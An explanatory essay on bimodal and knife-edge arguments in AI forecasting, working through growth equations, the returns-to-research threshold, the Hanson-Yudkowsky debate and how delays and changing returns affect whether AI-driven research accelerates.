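# Bimodal and knife-edge arguments in AI forecasting, and how to test them

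## Background: feedback, growth rates and the threshold at one

Some people who study artificial intelligence think that a middling pace of progress is unstable, so progress will either run away or stall, with little in between. Their forecast is bimodal, meaning that its probability distribution has two separate peaks with a less likely region between them. A forecaster who is unsure how fast AI will progress would ordinarily put most weight on the middle instead. The case for two peaks usually starts from a knife-edge, a result that holds only if a parameter has one exact value, so that any small change gives a different kind of outcome.

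People make bimodal arguments about the speed of AI research, the date of advanced AI and competition between developers. Some claim that research will either keep accelerating once AI does it or slow down as good ideas run out. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that growth in investment and in the research workforce will start to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so the world will probably either have artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people at most intellectual work) by about then or see progress slow significantly. The claim about competition is that either one developer wins everything or nobody keeps a lead. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a reason to take the first outcome seriously: AI that improves AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a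 few months behind.

The argument that outcomes will split like this relies mostly on feedback and on growth mathematics that economists developed for other purposes.

### How AI speeds up AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord notes that the process can repeat, with each system building a more capable successor. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input limits the process.

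A partial version of the loop already runs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. They describe how better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. That workforce could become far larger than the thousands of researchers frontier companies employ. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. Models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that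 expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

Chan and colleagues also list four frictions. Research has diminishing returns, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, simply take time.

AI can improve both hardware and software, but the software feedback loop is much faster. A company can use a better AI system in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Much of the theory therefore holds the stock of chips fixed and models the effects of software improvements alone.

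### Three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the level of AI software, and suppose that its speed of improvement depends only on how good it already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, k is a constant, and p is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time, which equals kA^(p−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

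If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and growth is sub-exponential. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and growth is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is super-exponential. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months gives the following sequences.

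| Feedback exponent | Kind of growth | Months for doublings 1 to 5 | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | Sub-exponential | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |
| p = 1 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| p = 1.5 | Super-exponential | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |

Sub-exponential growth can still continue without limit. With p = 0.5, A grows with the square of time, and with p = 0 it grows linearly. When forecasters describe progress as "fizzling out" in these cases, they mean that the percentage gains shrink. Improvements could still be very large if p is slightly below 1.

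In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only about 41 months. This is singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held forever. When p is above 1, that date comes 1/((p−1)g) after the start, where g is the initial growth rate, so a higher exponent and a faster start both bring it closer. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the path well but stops matching reality somewhere before the critical date.

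### The standard research equation

Where would p come from? Most recent models take their starting point from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation for how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computation is needed to reach a given level of AI performance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings of A.

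L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive that labour is. Doubling the number of researchers working at once usually produces less than twice the progress, because they may duplicate each other's work and a large organisation spends more of its time on coordination. The exponent λ allows for this. With λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the pace of progress by only about 41 per cent.

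The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The percentage growth rate of A is δ L^λ A^(−β), so if β = 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, the rate halves when A quadruples.

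Economists would call λ and 1−β elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. When λ = 0.5, one per cent more labour speeds up progress by about half a per cent.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, the equation gives sub-exponential growth, because the exponent on A is 1−β, which is below 1. Jones's account of steady technological growth therefore needed a research workforce that itself kept growing. How fast must it grow? For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In percentage terms, λ times the growth of labour must equal β times the growth of A, and so A grows λ/β times as fast as labour does. That ratio is the returns to software research:

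r = λ/β

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes the returns to software research, r, as 1 if doubling the researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples software efficiency. More exactly, r is the number of doublings of software efficiency produced by one doubling of cumulative research input, the total research done so far. This definition comes from summing the research equation over time. Tadepalli shows that A^β then rises in proportion to the running total of L^λ. When labour grows at a steady rate, that total eventually rises in proportion to cumulative labour raised to the power λ, so A rises in proportion to cumulative labour raised to the power λ/β.

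### What changes when AI supplies the labour

So far the labour has come from outside the equation. Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers this stock can support: if each one needs half as much computation, the same chips run twice as many. Ord writes this as

L = CA

Putting CA in place of L in the research equation gives

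dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are both constant, δC^λ is just a constant k, and the result is the simple growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with

p = 1 + λ − β

The definition of r says that λ = rβ, so the same exponent can be written as

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Because β is positive, p exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 1. A doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and so doubles research effort. If r is above 1, that doubling of effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it produces less than one, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, but some argue that an r of exactly 1 would be an improbable coincidence.

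Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold more generally. They trace each path through which an increase in A affects the pace of further improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add the results. The simple case has two paths. The direct path, on which past progress makes new ideas harder to find, has elasticity 1−β. The other path runs through the AI workforce, where one per cent more efficiency gives one per cent more labour and therefore λ per cent faster progress. The sum is again 1 + λ − β. This form of the condition can also include further loops, such as AI earning money that buys more chips.

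Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. The gap of 0.39 is a modest-looking excess over the threshold, but it compounds, because each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, then after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start. The example is hard to reconcile with the theory, since a λ of 1.40 would mean that adding researchers increases research output more than proportionally, while Tadepalli and Ord both cap λ at 1.

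Setting L = CA leaves out human researchers and treats a better AI system as equivalent to more copies of an old one. That equivalence is nearly a matter of arithmetic when the improvement reduces the computation needed to run a system, because the same hardware can then run more copies. But when the improvement reduces the computation needed for training, a company can use the savings to train a more capable system, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that effective labour then rises in proportion.

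### One letter for two quantities

The papers use the letter r for two different quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research, while Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent in the growth equation. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1 and they are equal when β = 1, but elsewhere they differ. For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the returns to research are 2 but the exponent is only 1.25, so each doubling takes about 84 per cent as long as the last. Mistaking the 2 for the exponent would imply that each doubling takes half as long. From here on, r means λ/β and p means the exponent. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so also depends on β.

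### What "intelligence explosion" means

The terminology is less settled than the algebra. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms used in 28 publications from Good onwards and found that most authors had coined a term nobody else adopted. Even shared terms vary in meaning. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, which is roughly that, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity gains compound. Ord uses the term for any case of AI helping to build better AI, even if humans do nearly all the work or the gains soon die out.

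The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The related term "singularity" also has several meanings. Vernor Vinge (1993) used it for the point beyond which our old models fail, and William Nordhaus (2021) used it for a threshold of 20 per cent economic growth a year.

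Because of these differences, people who disagree only about what words mean can seem to disagree about the future. For example, a company that had automated all of its research while r was 0.8 would have achieved recursive self-improvement in Favaro and Clark's sense, but its progress would still be slowing down.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" has Ord's wide sense, which doesn't imply any particular speed. Self-sustaining acceleration is growth whose rate keeps rising without growth in any outside input. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed, which is close to Tadepalli's definition. In the simple equation above, such an explosion happens when r is greater than 1.

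## The knife-edge argument, premise by premise

In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself would almost certainly either stall or run away. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the runaway case, in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours.

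### Folding improvement back on itself

Yudkowsky explained the idea with savings. A bondholder who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, but one who uses it to buy more bonds sees the sum grow exponentially. Reinvesting changes the kind of growth as well as the amount. Yudkowsky expected a similar change once AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. Natural selection had built human brains, which then built technology while staying roughly constant themselves. With self-improving AI, the technology would also improve the intelligence that builds it.

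Self-improvement need not lead to rapid growth. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up by perhaps 50 per cent, but only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to them and then stopped improving. But Yudkowsky thought only a narrow range of conditions would lead to anything between such cases and runaway growth. He argued that a chain of growth equations that feeds back into itself "should either flatline or blow up", and that it would take "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" to pass through the "soft-takeoff keyhole", his name for this narrow range.

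Yudkowsky's simplest calculation used Moore's Law, the tendency of computing power to double about every 18 months. It assumed that the chip designers were software running on their latest chips. The first doubling would take 18 months. The second would take 18 months of the designers' time but only nine calendar months, because they would think twice as fast. The third would take four and a half months, and the infinite series of doublings would take three years in total. He called this unrealistic and used it only to illustrate how feedback affects a growth curve.

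The calculation has p = 2 in the notation of the standard research equation, because it assumes that a fixed amount of research effort gives exponential progress (β = 0, meaning ideas never get harder to find). But Yudkowsky himself pointed out elsewhere that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips. If that growing effort produced the exponential trend, β is above 0 and p is below 2, possibly below 1. Past exponential progress therefore doesn't imply explosive progress once the loop closes.

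### The reactor comparison

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he called the key unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves by putting its gains back into more computing power, faster thinking or better algorithms. He introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after every step but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. The last step raised k to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

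By analogy, Yudkowsky described three cases. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If k is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky defended this last case, and he still expected any particular self-improving mind to face a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy. He allowed for a border region of slow, steady self-improvement, but thought it "need not be wide" and that a mind inside it would be moving towards the explosion anyway.

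In a footnote, he warns that he intended no argument by analogy, and the reactor does differ from the growth equation in an important way. Neutrons multiply in proportion to the number already present, so p is always 1, and k determines whether the number shrinks or grows. Crossing k = 1 turns decay into exponential growth, whereas crossing r = 1 turns slowing growth into accelerating growth. A reactor with k just below 1 can't sustain its reaction, but AI research with r just below 1 keeps making rapid progress for a long time.

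### Hanson's replies

Hanson first objected on empirical grounds. He imagined a start-up that surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate. The founders argue that even a 0.1 per cent chance of the faster growth justifies a million-dollar investment, since it would bring in billions. Hanson wrote that investors should be sceptical, even if demand grows explosively in half of the possible models, because very few million-dollar investments have ever brought in billions.

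Yudkowsky agreed that most AI designs would never take off, but said that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had met such forecasts. He also thought that many of the diminishing returns in human economies came from poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, and that these causes wouldn't plausibly affect a single mind. Hanson replied that a much more basic cause was that people take the easiest gains first.

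Hanson also denied that feedback loops were new. Better transport lets people trade over larger distances, which supports more specialised firms, including firms that improve transport. In a typical economy, dozens of factors develop together and form several such loops, yet growth has usually been exponential. It jumped suddenly to a faster rate three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. A model containing only two factors that speed each other up can easily give infinite growth, but "for a real foom that loop needs to be real strong", stronger than everything that slows it. In 2013 he added that many growth factors had come and gone over the last few million years, so one more was unlikely to cause another jump unless there was a specific reason to think it unusually powerful.

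This is good evidence against being confident of a runaway. It is weaker evidence about what happens when AI supplies the research labour, because human brains stayed roughly the same throughout the history of technology, as Yudkowsky kept pointing out. Neither man's historical examples show whether r is above or below 1 for AI software. Finding out requires direct measurement.

### How economists got rid of their knife-edges

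The term "knife-edge" came into growth economics in 1956, when Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, criticised what he called the Harrod-Domar model, after Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In his version, producing a unit of output takes fixed amounts of capital and labour. Suppose that people save 10 per cent of output and that it takes four units of capital to produce one unit of output a year. Capital can then grow by 2.5 per cent a year. If the labour force grows faster than that, a growing number of workers have no machines to use, and if it grows more slowly, a growing number of machines have no workers. Capital and labour can both stay fully used only if their growth rates, which are unrelated, are equal. Solow later recalled that, on this theory, the history of capitalism should have alternated between long periods of worsening unemployment and worsening labour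 shortage.

The knife-edge came from the assumption that firms use capital and labour in fixed proportions. Solow let firms vary the mix. When labour grows faster than capital, each worker has less capital to use, and each unit of capital produces more. The same savings rate then makes capital grow faster, until it keeps up with labour. Under ordinary assumptions, the economy settles at the growth rate of the labour force wherever it starts.

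Solow also described a case in which the economy has two stable levels of capital per worker with an unstable level between them. The economy's starting point determines which stable level it reaches. This case is closer to Yudkowsky's "bottleneck or breakthrough" than an exact exponent is, because he thought a mind would stall or take off depending on how intelligent it was at the start.

According to Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, Harrod's 1939 essay was about instability over the medium run, meaning why economies tend to run below their potential, and contained no production function of the kind Solow attributed to him. Harrod also disliked the label. HET Website's *The Harrod-Domar Model* quotes him in 1970: "I hope that we shall hear no more of the 'Harrod knife-edge.'"

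A similar problem arose in theories of research. Several models from around 1990 had, in effect, β = 0, which made the exponent on A exactly 1. A fixed number of researchers then produced steady exponential growth. With a slightly higher exponent growth would have exploded, and with a slightly lower one it would have faded. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that nothing justified the exact value. The models also implied that more researchers should mean permanently faster growth, but the number of researchers in rich countries had risen several-fold and growth had not sped up. In Jones's own equation, β is positive and no parameter needs an exact value. Growth settles at a rate that depends on how fast an outside input grows, as in Solow's model.

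### The argument in five steps

In terms of the research equation, the knife-edge argument runs as follows.

1. The loop closes: AI does the research, and better AI does it faster.
2. Returns to research follow a power law with a constant exponent.
3. Nothing holds the feedback exponent p at exactly 1.
4. Nothing else drives growth.
5. So middling outcomes are improbable.

Yudkowsky never wrote the argument out this way, and he doubted that any equation could predict the path of a self-improving AI. But under these assumptions, his keyhole becomes the threshold at r = 1.

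### Premise 1: the loop closes

A feedback loop can be weak, and Yudkowsky tested for this by imagining a change in the output and estimating how much the pace of research would respond. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been limited to computers from 1998, the next doubling would have taken about 19 months instead of 18. With computers from 2018, it might have taken 17. Faster chips would hardly have affected the pace because the engineers still had to do the thinking. If the engineers had been software running on those chips, hardware six doublings better would have made them work 64 times as fast.

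AI research in 2026 is somewhere between these cases, and a small extension of the model shows why that matters. Suppose that human labour is fixed, and that one per cent more AI labour adds only a per cent to total research labour, where a is between 0 and 1. The feedback exponent becomes

p = 1 + aλ − β

which exceeds 1 only if r is greater than 1/a. If a is one half, r has to exceed 2. The threshold is still there, but a value of r that would give a runaway under full automation can give slowing growth under partial automation. Research also needs experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments need a lot of computing power and better software doesn't reduce that need much.

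In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without it being able to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. Progress up to 2026 has looked more like this than like an AI that started out stupid and improved itself unaided. But AI is contributing more to its own improvement as it takes over more of the coding at AI companies, so premise 1 could still become true.

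### Premise 2: a constant exponent

Yudkowsky himself expected progress to be much less smooth than a power law. He expected improvements to come easily at some times and with difficulty at others, along with sudden insights that simplify a whole range of problems and windfalls such as an AI gaining access to thousands of extra computers. His 2013 report lists processes with quite different returns. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, while human evolution shows no sign that each advance in brain design took ten times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all of these processes.

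The constant exponent comes from growth economics, where it makes the equations solvable and is often a fair approximation over the range of the data. But in the knife-edge argument, a small departure from p = 1 builds up into a runaway or a slowdown only if it keeps the same sign for many doublings. If r starts at 1.1 and falls to 0.9 as researchers use up the easy ideas, progress speeds up for a while and then slows down (see the next section). The constant exponent is the least secure premise, because nobody has observed the returns to AI research at the levels of capability where the argument applies.

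### Premise 3: nothing holds the exponent at 1

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, p equals 1 only if λ = β. Here, λ depends on how well researchers work together, while β depends on how many easy ideas remain. The research equation contains no mechanism that connects them, and without one, exact equality would be a coincidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, mentions exact equality only in a footnote and sets it aside as a "knife-edged scenario".

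Premise 3 is probably true, but Solow's example is a reason for some caution, because a model with fixed proportions could not show the adjustment that removed his knife-edge. Yudkowsky conceded in the debate that a similar adjustment might make progress look exponential over short enough periods, even inside a single mind, because the mind would keep moving effort to wherever the returns were best. But this tendency is different from a force that returns p to 1 after every disturbance, and nobody in the debate proposed such a force.

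It supports less than it seems to, though. What it makes improbable is growth that is exactly exponential for ever, and no forecast of the next ten or twenty years depends on that. To see how much room there is around the exact value, let β = 1, so that p = r, and take the first doubling of software efficiency as the unit of time. Each doubling then takes q = 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one, and ten doublings take

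1 + q + q² + … + q⁹ = (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q)

units, or simply 10 if q = 1. Ten doublings are an improvement of about a thousandfold.

| Returns to software research (r) | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 | 0.29 |
| 1.05 | 8.6 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 11.7 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 20.2 | 3.48 |

The rows for r = 1.05 and r = 0.95 are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the equation held for ever, software would reach infinity with r = 1.05 and improve ever more slowly with r = 0.95. Yet if the first doubling takes six months, the two paths are only about four months apart after five doublings, and the thousandfold improvement takes 4.3 years on the first and 5.9 on the second. With r = 1.05, software has to improve about a millionfold before the doubling time halves.

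Suppose a forecaster counts an outcome as middling if ten doublings take between half and twice as long as they would under exponential growth. With β = 1, every r from about 0.8 to about 1.27 qualifies. With β = 0.5, the range widens to about 0.6 to 1.53, because a given change in r moves p by only half as much. Both ranges are wide enough to hold a good deal of probability. How much they hold depends on the forecaster's uncertainty about r, which a later section discusses.

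The range narrows over longer runs. For 60 doublings with β = 1, it shrinks to roughly 0.97 to 1.04, which is close to a knife-edge. This may explain part of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson took the runaway scenario to involve some 60 doublings of overall capability. Yudkowsky answered that the distance from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology might cover two to six powers of ten, or about 7 to 20 doublings. If these were doublings of software efficiency, the growth path would be far more sensitive to r over Hanson's range than over Yudkowsky's. But premise 2 is also much harder to satisfy over 60 doublings, since r would have to stay on the same side of 1 while software improved by a factor of about a billion billion.

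### Premise 4: nothing else drives growth

So far the stock of computing power, C, has been constant. Now let it grow at a proportional rate c. From the research equation with L = CA, the growth rate of software efficiency, g, is

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

The proportional rate at which g itself changes is λ times the growth rate of C plus (λ − β) times the growth rate of A:

(dg/dt)/g = λc − (β − λ)g

The first term on the right is the push from additional computing power. When r is below 1, β is greater than λ, and the second term is the drag from ideas getting harder to find faster than the extra AI labour can make up for. The drag increases with g, so the two eventually cancel. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing top and bottom by β gives the steady rate:

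g = λc/(β − λ) = c·r/(1 − r)

If r = 0.5, software efficiency eventually grows at rate c, the same rate as computing power. If r = 0.8 it grows at 4c, and if r = 0.9 at 9c. If compute doubles once a year and r = 0.9, software efficiency would eventually double nine times a year, a 512-fold annual improvement. Most people would call this an explosion, although r is below the threshold and the growth is only exponential.

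This steady growth is also stable. g falls when it is above the steady rate, because the drag then exceeds the push, and rises when it is below. Near the steady rate, the gap halves in a period equal to compute's doubling time divided by λ, which is two years if compute doubles annually and λ = 0.5. Below the threshold, with compute growing, small irregularities in the path of progress therefore die away, whereas Yudkowsky expected feedback to amplify every one of them. The economy in Solow's model and the research sector in Jones's converge to steady growth for much the same reason.

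Growing compute also turns exponential growth at exactly r = 1 into accelerating growth, because no drag offsets the push from compute and the growth rate rises without limit. Steady growth, which required r to be exactly 1 when compute was fixed, now occurs at every value between 0 and 1, and the steady rate rises smoothly with r from near zero to arbitrarily high values. There is still a threshold at r = 1, but progress below it can now be fast and steady.

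A forecaster could easily mistake the approach to a steady rate for a runaway. If λ is still 0.5, r is still 0.9, compute still doubles every year, and software efficiency is doubling once a year when AI takes over the research, the pace rises to three doublings a year after four years and 4.5 after six, and approaches nine. Research would accelerate for years after automation, but the acceleration would depend on new chips and would not be self-sustaining, so observing it would not show that r was above 1.

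Whether premise 4 is reasonable depends on the timescale. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that improves its software or takes over existing computers within weeks, too quickly for anyone to build new chip factories. Fixing c at zero is a fair approximation over that period, but a poor one over several years unless the supply of chips stops growing. If it did stop and r were below 1, the push would disappear and the steady growth rate would decline towards zero.

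### Step 5: are middling outcomes improbable?

Yudkowsky had another reason to think so, which doesn't depend on the exponent. He argued that computers run so much faster than brains that human timescales cover only a small part of the possible range. By his estimate, a processor core running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He therefore thought a self-improving AI would probably improve either much too slowly to matter to people or much too fast for them to follow.

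This argument is unpersuasive because the speed of progress is not a random draw from everything that physics allows. AI takes over research that people have been doing, on the same chips and with the same experiments, so the first doublings after the handover start from the pace that human researchers set. How far later doublings depart from that pace again depends on r, c and the time each step takes.

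The Chicago reactor shows how much the slow steps can matter. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in such a reaction emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Fermi's reactor needed these late neutrons to keep going, so its output doubled only every two minutes, which was slow enough for his team to control by hand. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

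## Delays, limits and changing returns

Advances in AI research take effect after a delay, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. A better algorithm doesn't speed up later research until somebody has tested it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, every gain in A speeds up research immediately, and p stays constant however good the software becomes. Without these two simplifications, a value of p above 1 no longer guarantees a runaway.

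### Acceleration without a singularity

Ord first replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). When software is at level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date at which growth would become infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral has a finite value and f(A) stays positive as A grows. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. With f(A) = A² and A₀ = 1, the integral equals 1, so software would become infinitely good after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite, so software would never become infinitely good.

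When f(A) is a power of A, the blow-up condition holds exactly when p is above 1, so all accelerating growth is singular. Other functions break this link. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log(A)

Here the growth rate is log(A), which rises with A, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases without limit, though extremely slowly, so A is finite at every date. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

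This equation is also a simple example of a changing exponent. Near any given level of A, it behaves like a power law with p = 1 + 1/log(A), which is about 1.14 when A is 1,000, 1.07 when A is a million and 1.05 when A is a billion. The exponent falls towards 1 as A grows but always stays above it. A forecaster who measured 1.14 and treated it as constant would predict a singularity, although the equation does not produce one.

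Ord suggests that AI research could follow such an equation if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A, because they learn a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to one with a power above 1, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, Ord accepts that the equation occupies a narrow zone, and with instant feedback this kind of growth has little practical importance. If ideas got even slightly harder to find, so that f(A) was A^0.99 log(A), growth would eventually be slower than exponential.

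### Generation time

Delays can change whether a growth model reaches infinity in finite time. The generation time is how long it takes to get from an AI system to its improved successor. Suppose this is fixed at one unit of time, and each generation adds f(A) to the system's level, A. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, successive systems have levels of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same f(A), dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

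The stepwise version cannot produce a singularity for any f(A), because a finite number of finite gains always adds up to a finite total. This is only mildly reassuring, because if each trip took six months, software in this example would still improve more than three-million-fold in two and a half years.

Generation times might also shrink, since faster AI researchers could finish each trip sooner. Ord proves that growth is then singular if and only if two conditions hold:

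1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.
2. A eventually passes every level, however high.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, so growth isn't singular even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, the total time is finite, at about 100 times the length of the first trip. Growth is then singular even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A, although the first million trips add only about 14. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will be over any period a forecaster cares about.

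The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described an explosion driven by shrinking generation times in 1985, long before Yudkowsky's similar calculation with Moore's Law. As Ord describes the model, each doubling of computer speeds again takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that infinitely many machine generations can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. If machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

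Suppose some part of the process takes a fixed time, however fast the designers think. Solomonoff's doubling times then shorten as before until they reach this minimum, and stay there.

| Minimum time per doubling | Time for ten doublings | Eventual improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | Infinite before the end of year 4 |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 16-fold |
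| 1 year | 11 years | 2-fold |

Any minimum removes the singularity and leaves exponential growth. A minimum of one month hardly changes the date of the thousandfold improvement, but a minimum of one year delays it by seven years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long the minimum is, as well as whether there is one.

How long each loop of AI improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, through months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model), to seconds for a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions). The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones kept going. Eth and Davidson also treat training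 time as a possible bottleneck in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI could shorten training runs by making them more efficient, but Ord expects the savings to stop at some finite limit.

If each trip improved A by a fixed percentage, progress would start as exponential growth at the pace of human research, speed up while AI shortened the generation time, and settle into much faster exponential growth once that time could shrink no further. It would then level off as the software approached a ceiling. That ceiling might be well below the physical limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks or the available training data can't take an AI system any further.

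### Why the threshold is hard to see

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts delay and changing returns into one model. Its measure of capability is logarithmic, so it rises by the same amount whenever the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks halves. Four quantities control the feedback:

- a is the recursive gain, the amount by which better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
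- χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is the hardening of the research frontier, meaning how quickly further progress gets more difficult. (Economists use the same letter for the elasticity of substitution, which is unrelated.)
- τ is the delay before an improvement raises research productivity.

The first three give a reproduction number similar to the one for an infectious disease:

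R = χa/σ

A small extra gain in capability leads to a larger one in each following cycle if R is above 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1. R equals r when AI does all the research, no gains are lost on the way and returns are constant, with a equal to λ and σ equal to β. Burtsev's version is more general because χ, a and σ can all change as AI improves. χ also depends on more than autonomy, since it can be high in a laboratory where people check AI's work efficiently and low in a fully automated one whose results keep failing their tests.

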